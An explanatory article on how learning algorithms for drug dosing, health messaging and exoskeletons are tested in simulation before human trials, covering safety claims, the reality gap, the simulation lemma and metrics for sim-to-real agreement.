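# From synthetic benchmarks to human trials: validating learning algorithms before they meet people

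## Learning algorithms, synthetic tests and claims of safety

A learning algorithm is a program that takes its behaviour from data or feedback rather than from rules written by hand. Researchers have built learning algorithms that choose drug doses, time health messages on phones and control robots that move near people. Before one of these programs treats, advises or physically assists anybody, its developers usually run synthetic tests, in which a stand-in replaces the people or the world they live in. The stand-in may be a computer model of a patient, a scripted user or a fixed set of questions. It always differs from the real thing, so developers have to work out how much a good result tells them about how the program will work with people.

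An early example comes from anaesthesia. *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (2014), by Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, describes a controller for propofol, a short-acting intravenous sedative. The controller worked from the bispectral index, a number between 0 and 100 that a monitor computes from the brain's electrical activity, with 100 meaning normal wakefulness. The task is difficult because a dose can take more than two minutes to show its effect, the same dose acts differently at different depths of sedation, and the controller cannot remove drug it has already given. Earlier medical work with reinforcement learning had used patients' data without letting an algorithm contribute directly to anyone's care. Moore's team tested its controller in simulation and then on healthy volunteers at Stanford. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) puts the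 number of volunteers at 15 and counts the study as the first of its kind in living people. The team reported more accurate and stable control than the published figures for other methods, and said that more rigorous clinical study was needed.

### Policies, rewards and versions

A policy is the rule an algorithm uses to choose an action in each situation. Moore's controller came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns its policy from the rewards that follow its own actions.

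Toothbrushing is a lower-stakes example than anaesthesia. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of Oralytics, a study that sends people messages to get them to brush better. Twice a day, an hour before the user's usual brushing time, the algorithm receives a description of the user's situation, called the state, which includes whether it is morning or evening, whether it is a weekend, and how the user brushed the day before. The algorithm then takes one of two actions: it sends a message or does nothing. The reward is the number of seconds the user then brushes. One component of the algorithm uses the accumulating data to estimate how much brushing to expect from each action in each state, and a second uses those estimates to choose the next action.

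Some of those picks have to be experiments. If the algorithm always took the action that looked best so far, it would never learn that another was better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes this process as "essentially trial and error learning" in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*. An experimental dose of a sedative can do much more harm than an unhelpful message about teeth, which is one reason developers like to do the trial and error in a simulator, a computer model meant to respond to the algorithm's actions as a real person or place would.

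The usual measure of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect. In the notation of robotics, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) lay out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, the value of a policy π is roughly

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E means the average over everything that could happen. A simulator score is typically an estimate of J or of something like it, computed in the simulator's world. It is an average of whatever the designers chose to reward.

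The *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper the FDA published in 2019, distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones, which continue to learn after their initial training. A locked algorithm does not change with use, so it always gives the same output for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes through a defined process in which it learns from new cases and is then updated to a new version. The same patient's data can therefore produce different outputs before and after an update. Reinforcement learning can produce either kind of algorithm. For example, a developer can train a policy in a simulator and lock it before it is used with patients.

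### The five parts of a safety claim

People often call an algorithm "safe" without saying what would prove them wrong. A usable safety claim names a version of the system, a harm, a rate that the harm will stay below, the people it covers and the conditions of use. Here is one for an invented learning algorithm that doses propofol:

> Version 2.1 of the controller will let blood oxygen fall below 90% for more than 15 seconds in fewer than 5 of every 100 healthy or mildly ill adults having a colonoscopy, with a nurse watching the monitor and an anaesthetist within call.

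The numbers come from SEDASYS, a real propofol system that worked by fixed rules and did no learning. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the main trial supporting its approval randomised 1,000 patients at eight centres to either the machine or ordinary sedation by a nurse. Among colonoscopy patients, 5% of those on the machine had the kind of oxygen drop described in the claim, compared with 15% of those sedated by a nurse.

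Suppose the invented controller has been tested only in a simulator, where it kept patients' sedation readings inside the target range 97% of the time. None of the five parts follows from that result.

A simulator score applies only to the exact version of the program that was tested. If the team later retunes the program or connects it to a different pump, patients are treated with a different system from the one that earned the score. The makers of SEDASYS had to assess how each change they made after testing affected the tests already done. This is tedious but manageable for a program that does not change on its own.

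The score also concerns sedation depth, while the safety claim concerns low oxygen. A designer could add oxygen to the reward, but it would still omit some other harm, and one harm can fall while another rises. SEDASYS patients had fewer oxygen drops than the comparison group, but more of them were sedated more deeply than intended (2.4% against 1.0%). Whether the machine was "safer" depended on which harm was compared, and the FDA's reviewers held up approval partly because of the deeper sedation.

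A rate of 97% might mean that every simulated patient was out of range 3% of the time, or that 97 patients in 100 were always in range and the other three never were. Trella and colleagues recommend reporting the 25th percentile of users' average rewards alongside the overall mean, to show how the people who do worst are faring. That helps, but it can still miss a harm that affects one person in fifty. Simulating more patients does not fix this either. Ten thousand would be enough to estimate the rate *in the simulator* to within a fraction of a percentage point, but would not reduce the error in the simulator itself.

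Small human trials involve real people, unlike synthetic tests, but too few of them to reliably reveal risks. If the true rate of oxygen drops were 5%, there would be about a 46% chance that none occurred in a trial of 15 patients. Even at 15%, the rate under ordinary sedation in the SEDASYS trial, that chance would be about 9%.

The simulator represents the adults in the claim with equations fitted to earlier patients. Moore and colleagues list age, sex, ethnicity, disease and surgery among the factors that alter a person's response to propofol, and add that the same person's response changes over time. The procedure matters too. Among patients having an upper endoscopy, where the tube goes down the throat, 12% of the SEDASYS group had drops in oxygen, compared with 17% of the comparison group. On the trial's main measure, which combined the depth and duration of the drops, the difference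 between the groups could have been due to chance.

Conditions may be the easiest part to forget. That same measure averaged 85 among colonoscopy patients on the machine at one centre and zero at two others. The centre with the high figure also did badly with ordinary sedation, which suggests that the cause was its patients or its practice more than the device. Staff also changed what the machine did. In 77% of colonoscopies they pressed a button for at least one extra dose, and these doses made up 27% of all the propofol the patients received. A simulator that left out these interventions would have tested a different treatment. Aljalbout and colleagues report a similar problem in robot simulators, which usually replace humans with simplified agents that move in preset patterns. This is part of the reality gap, the difference between a simulator and the setting it represents.

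### When the version keeps changing

When an algorithm adapts, the first part of the claim keeps changing. Suppose the propofol controller updates itself after every 20 patients. The version that passed the simulator treats only the first 20. The hundredth patient is treated by the fifth version, which has treated 19 people before and may never have been tested in a simulator. A trial with 1,000 patients would use 50 versions, and the overall harm rate would not describe any one of them. Repeating the trial would not produce the same 50 versions, because each update depends on which patients came before. In Oralytics, the algorithm updates weekly and each user takes part for 70 days, so it changes about ten times during one person's participation.

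In practice, medical algorithms are mostly locked, meaning they do not learn during use. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on the oversight of adaptive medical AI, reports that the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June of that year, and that devices on the market generally stay locked. China's regulator does not permit learning during use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026). In the European Union, an update can trigger a new assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) notes that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a static model.

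But locking an algorithm only guarantees that everyone knows which version is in use. The algorithm still slowly loses accuracy as patients, clinical habits and measuring equipment change. An adaptive algorithm can keep up with these changes, but its current form may be one that nobody has tested.

One way to allow some learning and still claim safety is to apply the claim to the process that produces new versions of an algorithm, rather than to a single version. The FDA takes this approach in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it plans, how it will develop and check each one, and what effect it expects. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and changes within the plan then need no new application. The plan covers only changes that someone foresaw, so it excludes unexpected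 learning, which is often what people wanted from the algorithm.

### Kinds of evidence, and the puzzle of first contact

Evidence about a learning algorithm comes in several kinds, here in order of how close they bring it to people:

1. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with an agreed way of scoring the answers.
2. A simulator test lets the algorithm act and has a computer model respond.
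3. Past records show what happened to real people when somebody else made the decisions.
4. In a silent trial the algorithm runs on live cases while its outputs stay hidden and affect nobody's care.
5. In supervised use the algorithm's actions reach people, and a trained person watches and can overrule them.
6. In autonomous use the algorithm acts on people without anyone checking each decision.

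Tests that come closer to people are not better in every respect. A simulator responds to what the algorithm does, although it includes no real people. That response is missing from records and silent trials, which involve real people but don't let the algorithm act on them. If the propofol controller would have given a larger dose than the anaesthetist did, the record cannot show how the patient would have responded. Supervised use is the first kind of test in which real people respond to the algorithm's own actions, but the supervisor catches some of the errors, so the harm rate reflects the algorithm and the supervisor together.

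First contact, the first time an algorithm's actions affect real people, usually happens during supervised use. To learn whether a test predicts harm, researchers need both the test result and the harm rate in people for the same systems. But a new system has no harm rate until people have been exposed to it, and the test was meant to decide whether to expose them. Ordinary caution makes this problem worse, because developers advance only the versions that score well. Nobody finds out whether the low-scoring versions would have hurt anyone.

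The simulator can have the same gap. When Trella and colleagues built one for Oralytics, all the earlier brushing data came from people who had received no messages. The team therefore had to rely on experts' plausible guesses about how users respond to messages, which was what the simulator most needed to include.

First tests on people can still be justified despite this puzzle, because they can start small. An ethics board, the committee that must approve research on people, can approve a study of a few closely watched patients on evidence that would be too weak for a study of a few thousand. SEDASYS was tested this way, starting with two prototype studies of ten subjects each. The next study had 96 patients and an anaesthesiologist in the room, who ran the machine for half of them and stood by for the rest. Only then did the 1,000-patient trial go ahead without an anaesthesiologist. One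 of the 96 patients failed to respond to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle for two minutes. One case in 96 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 20, so nobody could have known at that stage whether it was a fluke. The rate could be put at about 2% only after the machine had been used on another 496 people, 12 of whom were sedated more deeply than intended.

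## Why behaviour learned in simulation can fail outside it

Robotics has the most developed account of the reality gap, partly because engineers can repeat their tests. They can have a robot arm pick up the same cup many times, both in the simulator and on the bench, whereas researchers can't anaesthetise one patient a hundred times to find a simulator's errors.

### Measuring the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the reality gap mainly into a dynamics gap and a perception gap. The dynamics gap is the simulator's error about what happens next:

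G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as joint angles and speeds, and a is the action the robot takes. T_sim(· | s, a) is the simulator's probability distribution over next states, and T_real is the true distribution. D is any measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero when they match. E is an average over the states and actions that occur in the real setting.

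The perception gap is the simulator's error about what the robot's sensors will report:

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

O(· | s) gives the probability of each possible sensor reading when the true state is s. The average is again over real states.

Engineers need real data to measure either gap, and common situations dominate both averages. A walking simulator could be almost perfect for ordinary steps and very inaccurate for stumbles, but if stumbles were rare, those errors would barely affect the average.

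The performance gap concerns one policy's score:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

J(π) is again the policy's expected total reward, and the bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A crude simulator can still produce a small performance gap. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, used a simulator that favoured speed and variety over realistic images. Their policy picked up objects in 79.9% of attempts in simulation and 83.2% on a real robot. But a small gap doesn't make a policy good, since a robot that never moves would score the same in both places. A small gap for one policy also doesn't show that simulated and real scores rise and fall together across policies.

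### Where the errors come from

Contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. When a real gripper closes on a sponge, the sponge deforms, the friction depends on how fast the surfaces slide, and the grip can switch between sticking and slipping. Simulators usually replace all this with contact at single points, or with a spring and a damper, because those are quick to compute. A robot trained that way may drop things it could hold in the simulator. Exoskeletons, powered frames that people wear to help them move, have the same problem because their straps stretch and slip where they meet the body. *Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations* (2026) instead treats the device's joints as rigidly aligned with the wearer's, which makes a controller easier to move between devices but ignores this movement of the straps.

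A simulator can have the right equations but the wrong values for mass, friction and inertia, which are hard to measure exactly. A robot arm trained in simulation with a load lighter than the real one will tend to stop short of its target.

Real sensor errors also follow patterns that simulators usually leave out. Simulators often add random noise of a fixed size to every reading, but real noise varies with temperature, lighting and movement, and one bad reading often follows another. Depth cameras, for example, tend to lose data at the edges of objects, where it is needed to position a gripper.

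Delays matter most in tasks that depend on timing. In many simulators, motors deliver the requested force instantly, but real motors lag, and messages between real components arrive late or get lost. Someone walking at 110 steps a minute takes about 1.1 seconds to complete a full stride, so an exoskeleton that is a tenth of a second late is nearly a tenth of a stride behind. It could push a leg forwards after it had started to swing back.

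A simulator matched to a new robot may no longer match it a year later, because the robot's parts wear. Gears loosen and materials lose stiffness. An ageing battery supplies less voltage under load, so the motors produce less force than the policy's output specifies. Motors also behave differently when hot.

Models of people are probably the weakest part of these simulations. Even simulators that use a detailed model of the body instead of the usual preset movements leave out a lot of behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning and Control of a Lower Extremity Exoskeleton for Squat Assistance* (2021) tested its controller on a simulated wearer whose muscles resisted stretching but never contracted. The paper argues that this made the test harder, because a limp body pulls on the straps more than a cooperative one does. That argument is reasonable for a cooperative wearer, but it doesn't cover someone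 who is startled and pushes against the machine.

People also change how they move once a machine starts helping them. In *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured this in eight healthy adults wearing a hip exoskeleton. With assistance, the hip's range of motion increased from 44 to 62 degrees at the same walking speed. A simulator that replayed recordings of unassisted walking would have missed this change. The team's simulated wearer could adapt, but nobody knows yet whether it adapted as people do. In the simulation, adding the unpowered device made several hip muscles less active. In the calf, the soleus also became less active, while the gastrocnemius became more active. Real wearers used 13.1% more energy with the unpowered device than without it, but the team has yet to measure which of their muscles were responsible.

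### How a policy comes to exploit mistakes

Reinforcement learning changes a policy to raise its score. In a simulator, that score is the policy's real value plus the simulator's error about that policy, so training can raise the score by increasing either one.

If 1,000 policies would all score 50 in reality, and a simulator misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best simulated score will be about 66. The policy with that score is no better than the others, and its extra 16 points are all error. Picking the highest score is enough to cause this, even if no program detects a flaw in the simulator. Training can make the problem worse because it keeps adjusting the policy, which can push it further into exploiting whichever flaw raises the score most. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score very well by exploiting a simulator's inaccuracies,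 and that moving such policies to a real robot can endanger people nearby. If the flaw is in the simulated human, a policy may come to depend on reactions that no real person has.

The designers' own reward can also contain the mistake. At one stage of training, Yuan and colleagues rewarded their simulated exoskeleton at each hip in proportion to

u² × sign(uω)

where u is the device's torque, or turning force, as a fraction of its maximum, and ω is the speed at which the hip is turning. The sign is +1 when the device pushes in the direction of movement and −1 when it pushes against it. Because the reward grows with the square of the torque, the best strategy is to push as hard as possible and reverse the instant the leg does. When the team stopped training after this stage, the controller did almost exactly that. It ran at maximum torque for most of the stride and reversed abruptly around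 the moment the foot left the ground. The reward also had penalties for high forces on the joints and feet, but these did not prevent it. Yuan's team judged that such jolts to the hip would raise safety concerns in a real device.

The final stage of training used a reward that penalised large torques, which fixed the jolts. But when the team skipped the earlier stage, the controller's torque peaked at only 14% of the maximum, compared with 83% after the full training. The team had also removed a reward for keeping the hip close to its recorded path, because the exoskeleton could have earned it by holding the leg back.

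All these faults were visible in simulation to anyone who checked the torque curves as well as the score. A policy that exploits an error in the simulated physics is harder to detect. If the simulator wrongly shows a foot gripping a wet floor, all its curves will show a steady walk.

### How small errors compound

A simulator that is only slightly wrong at each step can be very wrong over a whole task. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) traces to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002.

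Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and let γ again be the discount on later rewards. A policy can then collect at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Suppose also that the simulator's rewards are correct and that its next-state probabilities are off by at most e in total variation. This means that the simulated and real probabilities of any event, such as "the robot is on the floor at the next step", differ by at most e.

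An error at one step can put up to e of the probability on the wrong next state. A wrong next state can change everything collected afterwards, which is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), and because this comes one step later it counts for γ times as much. One step's error therefore costs at most γe/(1 − γ). The same thing can happen at every later step, and adding up those discounted costs multiplies the total by 1/(1 − γ) again:

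| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ γe / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the right-hand side is 99. The highest possible score is 100, so a policy with a perfect simulated score is guaranteed only 1 point in reality. An error of 0.001 still allows a gap of 9.9 points. These are ordinary settings. Yuan and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, so the 100 steps that matter most cover two seconds of walking. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), so looking twice as far ahead roughly quadruples it.

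*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the lemma's usual bounds are quite loose at high discounts because of how they count compounding errors. It derives a tight bound, which grows less than in proportion to e. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright and nothing once it has fallen, with a discount of 0.99. In the simulator it never falls, but in reality it has a 1% chance of falling at every step and cannot get up. Its simulated score is 100 and its real score is about 50. This gap of about 50 points is the largest possible for these settings, because the simulated and real runs match until they first diverge, and the chance of that is at most 1% at each step. The gap is much smaller than the 99 points the usual bound allows, but still large for a simulator that is 99% right at each step. At 50 steps a second, this robot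 would fall after about two seconds on average.

Total variation can also exaggerate small errors in simulating physical machines. If a simulator without any randomness predicts a knee angle of 30.0 degrees and the true angle is 30.1, the predicted and true outcomes don't overlap, so e is 1, its largest possible value. Yet a walking controller that measures the knee again a fiftieth of a second later may easily correct the difference. A policy may therefore work even when the bound is useless, but small errors per step are not enough to show that it will.

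The survey also gives a version of the lemma for simulators fitted to data. In that version, the bound has an extra term for how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the behaviour that produced the data. Training tends to increase that distance, because the aim is usually to improve on what people were already doing.

### Narrowing the gap or working around it

In system identification, engineers measure the real machine and adjust the simulator's parameters, such as masses, friction, delays and control rates, until it reproduces the measurements. The method assumes that the simulator's equations have the right form and that the machine won't change after it is measured. If the equations describe a rigid leg but the real leg bends, adjusting the parameters won't correct the error. Some teams then train a second model to predict and correct the simulator's remaining errors, but this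 works only where they have real data. Several wrong settings can also fit the same recordings. For example, a simulated leg that is too heavy may be offset by a motor that is too strong. These settings can then produce different results in a new situation.

Domain randomisation accepts that the simulator will be wrong and trains the policy across many different versions of it. The policy is the one that maximises

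E[ J_μ(π) ]

where μ is one complete group of simulator settings, J_μ(π) is the policy's expected reward under those settings, and E averages over the range of settings that the designers chose. A robot might train with a heavy body and slippery floor in one run and a light body and slow sensors in the next. The hope is that reality will look like one more variation. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the method with some of robotics' most impressive results, including drones that race at champion level.

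Designers can vary only what the simulator contains. If it doesn't model loose straps, none of a thousand runs with different friction values will include one. Some methods widen the ranges of these values automatically as the policy improves, or train an adversary to knock the robot off balance, but they find harder cases only of the problems that designers have already included. Averaging scores across simulators can also hide failures, since a policy that makes the wearer fall in 1 simulator out of 100 may lose only about 1% of its score.

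Limits on speed and force reduce the consequences of errors more directly. A slow robot is less sensitive to delays and to mistakes about mass or friction, and a weak push usually does less damage than a strong one. Yuan's simulated exoskeleton could apply up to 25 newton metres of torque at each hip. For the human trial, the team lowered the limit to 15, which gave a peak of about 12 in practice, and an operator stood by with an emergency stop. This approach assumes that harm grows with speed or force, but a gentle push at the wrong moment on a staircase could still cause a fall. The limits also have to be in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues note that engineers often add safety mechanisms such as virtual walls only to the real robot, so the policy controls a machine that behaves differently from the one it trained on.

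### An exoskeleton controller trained wholly in simulation

The best-known attempt to move a policy directly from simulation to a device people wear is *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Tuning an exoskeleton usually takes long sessions with each wearer. Luo's team wanted one controller for walking, running and climbing stairs that needed no human experiments before use.

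Their simulated wearer was 170 cm tall, weighed 72 kg and had 208 muscles. It learned to move from ten seconds of recorded motion for each activity, all from one person. The team trained three neural networks together. One learned to follow the recorded movements, another worked out which muscles to activate to produce them, and the third controlled the exoskeleton. The third network's reward favoured low muscle effort, smooth assistance and good balance. The simulated straps were springs and dampers, so the device could shift against the body. The team used domain randomisation, varying the exoskeleton's mass, friction and sensor delay, and the strength of the wearer's leg muscles. Training took about eight hours on one graphics card.

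The finished controller needed only the angle and speed of each thigh, measured by a motion sensor strapped to each leg. The team loaded it onto a 3.2 kg hip exoskeleton without further tuning. Eleven able-bodied people aged 22 to 34 took part, eight in each activity. The team estimated how much energy the participants used from the last two minutes of each five-minute session.

| Activity | Participants | Average energy saved, compared with no exoskeleton | Range |
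|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.25 m/s | 5 men, 3 women | 24.3% | 19.9–30.8% |
| Running at 2.0 m/s | 8 men | 13.1% | 7.6–20.8% |
| Climbing 65 steps a minute | 8 men | 15.4% | 8.7–25.7% |

This is strong evidence that a policy can cross the reality gap and help people. Every participant saved energy in every activity they tried, although their weights ranged from 45 to 109 kg and the simulated wearer had only one build. The wearers' good health may have helped. The device's peak torque was 18 newton metres, about the effect of a 1.8 kg weight hanging a metre from the joint, and a fit young adult can probably absorb a badly timed push of that size.

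It is much weaker evidence about safety. The experiments measured energy, movement and torque, and were not designed to estimate how often people would stumble or get hurt. Even if none of the 11 participants had stumbled, each person's true risk of stumbling could have been nearly one in four. Nine had used an exoskeleton before, and only one participant took part in the outdoor test, which went from walking to running to stairs without a break.

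If the hip's range of motion differs by more than 50% from the recorded movement, the exoskeleton's controller cuts its assistance to zero and leaves the wearer in full control. That is a sensible default for a healthy adult. But movement also becomes unusual during a stumble, and the study leaves open whether suddenly losing help would make a fall more or less likely. Luo and colleagues suggest that future controllers might actively help the wearer recover. They also say that their controller is not directly applicable to people with impaired walking, who are among those with the most to gain from an exoskeleton.

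Later studies have repeated the main result, with smaller savings. All eight adults in Yuan's trial used less energy with the exoskeleton than without it, by 9.1% on average. The average saving was 19.7% compared with wearing the 5.94 kg device switched off. Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2026 controller by Barati and colleagues that saved 15.2% with a 2.9 kg device. Yuan's trial isn't a fully independent check on Luo's, since Xianlian Zhou co-authored both papers.

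In *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*, Park, Song and Kang (2026) trained a controller without any recorded human motion. They compared the torque pattern on the real device with the simulated pattern at the same speeds and slopes, and found an average correlation of 0.82. The controller therefore behaved largely as it had in simulation, but this correlation doesn't show whether it helped the wearer.

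A controller also can't learn from simulation how strong a push each person would like. In *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore had their controller learn only the timing of its assistance in simulation. Six able-bodied participants then set the strength by saying which of two settings they preferred.

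Work on people with impaired movement is at an earlier stage. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) describes a method for training controllers for healthy users and people with muscle weakness, and notes that earlier real-world tests of simulation-trained controllers had used healthy participants. *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation via Simulation-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* proposes a controller for people who have had a stroke. Recordings of how stroke patients walk are scarce, so the method simulates them by adding clinical features to healthy walking. It keeps the controller's actions inside a "safe corridor" that clinicians can interpret. It then adjusts the controller using a few samples from real patients, which are its main protection against any feature of a stroke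 patient's walk that the designers did not think to add.

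## How much simulated results say about real performance

A simulator can rank two policies correctly but give a poor estimate of how well either one works. A team with twenty candidate controllers and time to try three on a real machine mainly needs the right ranking. A team that wants to claim its controller harms fewer than 1 user in 100 needs the simulated harm rate to be close to the real one. Most of the published evidence is about ranking, and nearly all of it comes from robot arms that handle objects.

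### Measuring agreement

The sim-to-real correlation coefficient comes from *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), a study of robots that find their way around buildings. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the simulated and real scores of several policies:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here xᵢ is policy i's score in simulation, yᵢ is its score in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies. A value of +1 means the policies lie on a rising straight line. If the value is near 0, developers can't use the simulator to choose between policies, even if they all work well in reality.

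This coefficient has two weaknesses, according to Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. It measures only how well a straight line fits, so it marks down a simulator that puts every policy in the right order along a curve. It also becomes unstable when the policies have similar real scores, because the noise in a few real trials can then change it a lot. The team proposed another measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

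MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · Vᵢⱼ

N is the number of policies, R is a policy's real score, and Vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula finds the largest gap in real score between it and any policy the simulator wrongly ordered it against, then averages these gaps over all the policies, so zero is a perfect result. Swapping two policies that really succeed 80% and 20% of the time therefore raises the result much more than swapping two that succeed 80% and 81% of the time.

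MMRV can also be misleading. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested a standard simulator on threading a rope through a clip. Its results had a correlation of only 0.24 with real results, yet its MMRV was better than that of another simulator with a correlation of 0.71. The team attributes this to nearly every policy failing in the standard simulator, which left few chances to rank them wrongly.

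Offline replay error needs no new real trials. Engineers take a recording of a real run, feed the same actions into the simulator, and measure how far the simulated run drifts from the real one:

E_replay = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ(sim) − sₜ(real)‖²

where sₜ is the state at step t, such as the position of the arm, and T is the number of steps. Li, Hsu and colleagues used a similar measure to set the stiffness and damping of their simulated arms from existing recordings. The attraction for medicine is obvious, since hospitals already have recordings of what was done to patients and what followed. But the policy makes no decisions during a replay. The error can be small even if the simulator's camera images would have led the policy to do something else.

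### Good rankings with wrong rates

SimFoundry is a system that builds a simulated scene from one video of a real one. In Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, its makers compared simulated and real success rates on seven tasks and reported an average correlation of 0.911 and an average MMRV of 0.018. These are very good figures. The results for stacking dishes were as follows, for three general-purpose robot policies:

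| Policy | Success on the real robot | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation here is 0.88 and the MMRV is zero, even though π0 never failed on the real robot and failed two out of three times in simulation. The 30-point difference between π0 and π0.5 in simulation doesn't affect the MMRV because the two tied on the real robot.

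Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 36 percentage points on the three harder tasks, including this one, and by 9 points on the four easier tasks. The average correlation was about 0.9 in both groups, so it did not reflect this fourfold difference in error. Simulation overestimated some success rates, such as GR00T N1.7's at clearing a table (28% in simulation, 8% in reality), and underestimated others, so adding a fixed correction to the simulated scores would not make them accurate.

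Three policies are also very few for estimating a correlation. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and each followed a bell curve, three policies would still show a correlation of 0.88 or more about one time in six.

Ranawaka's team raised the average correlation between simulated and real results on the harder tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting the simulated runs partway through, for example with a drawer already open. The real robot still performed the complete task. This is a sensible way to rank policies that would otherwise all fail at the drawer, but the simulated score is then the success rate on a shorter task.

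Rankings survive such errors because errors that two policies share cancel out. Write err(π) for J_real(π) − J_sim(π), policy π's real score minus its simulated one. For any two policies π and μ,

[J_real(π) − J_real(μ)] − [J_sim(π) − J_sim(μ)] = err(π) − err(μ)

If the simulator underrates both policies by 40 points, the right-hand side is zero and the comparison is exact. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) develops this identity and tests it on 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, one that runs and one that walks. A standard physics simulator stood in for reality, and the simulator under test was a model trained on data from it. The learned model ranked about 98% of policy pairs correctly for running and about 90% for walking, even though its highest predicted score for walking was 136.5 and the highest true score was 171.

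Simulation errors that cancel out when systems are compared with each other still matter for a safety claim, which compares one system with a fixed limit. Suppose three controllers really harm 2%, 4% and 8% of users, but the simulated rates are 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is zero. Yet if the limit is 1.5%, two controllers pass in simulation even though all three exceed the limit in reality.

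A ranking could still indirectly support a safety claim if one of the ranked systems had a known harm rate in people. A team might then argue that its new controller is at least as safe as the one hospitals already use. But to show that the simulator ranks systems correctly *by harm*, the team would again need several systems with known harm rates in people.

### Agreement depends on the test

The correlation between simulated and real results varies with how a simulator is used. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared results from three simulators with 1,115 real runs of five robot policies. The average correlations were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. SIMPLER had the lowest, although Li, Hsu and colleagues had found a strong correlation when they tested it with other policies and tasks. VLA-Arena, another of the three, had a correlation of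 0.99 when the experimenters reworded the robot's instructions and 0.24 when they changed the lighting or blurred the images.

The real-world ranking also changed with the conditions. GR00T N1.7 ranked first of the five policies under changed images but fourth under reworded instructions. A developer who chose the top policy from one of these tests could have chosen one that did poorly on the other.

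The same study looked at what made the policies fail. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in where things were placed. In VLA-Arena, changed placement hurt performance most by far, so a team relying on it might have worked on the wrong weakness. REALM, the simulator with the best rankings, was the only one that matched the real robot's order, with unfamiliar objects hurting most, placement next and changed images least. Such agreement is arguably more useful for safety than a ranking, because it helps a team decide what to guard against in the first human trial.

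Light extra training on data from REALM raised the average correlation between simulated and real performance from 0.79 to 0.88, but too much could hide how a policy copes with new situations. The training also changes the policy, so the simulated score applies only to the retrained version.

### Simulators learned from video

Many of the newest robot simulators are models trained on recordings of robots at work, with no hand-coded physics. The model generates the next camera image from the previous images and the robot's action, so a policy can act inside the generated video as if it were controlling a real arm. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that success rates in these videos don't always match real ones but are valuable for ranking policies.

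In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a video model for each task on about 600 recordings, which took one person around six hours to collect. They ran several policies from 20 starting positions on each of four tasks, both in the model and on a real robot. Scores in the model correlated strongly with scores on the robot, but on three of the four tasks they were slightly higher in the model. The team recommends using the model to pick out good candidate policies. The starting positions came from the same range as the training recordings, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar situations.

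Video models seem to do worst in unfamiliar situations. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a model trained on a robot's undirected play predicted real success rates with a correlation of 0.88. Rival models tended to generate familiar outcomes or unrealistic movement when policies behaved in ways that were rare in their training data. For example, the video might show a robot picking up an object that it missed in reality.

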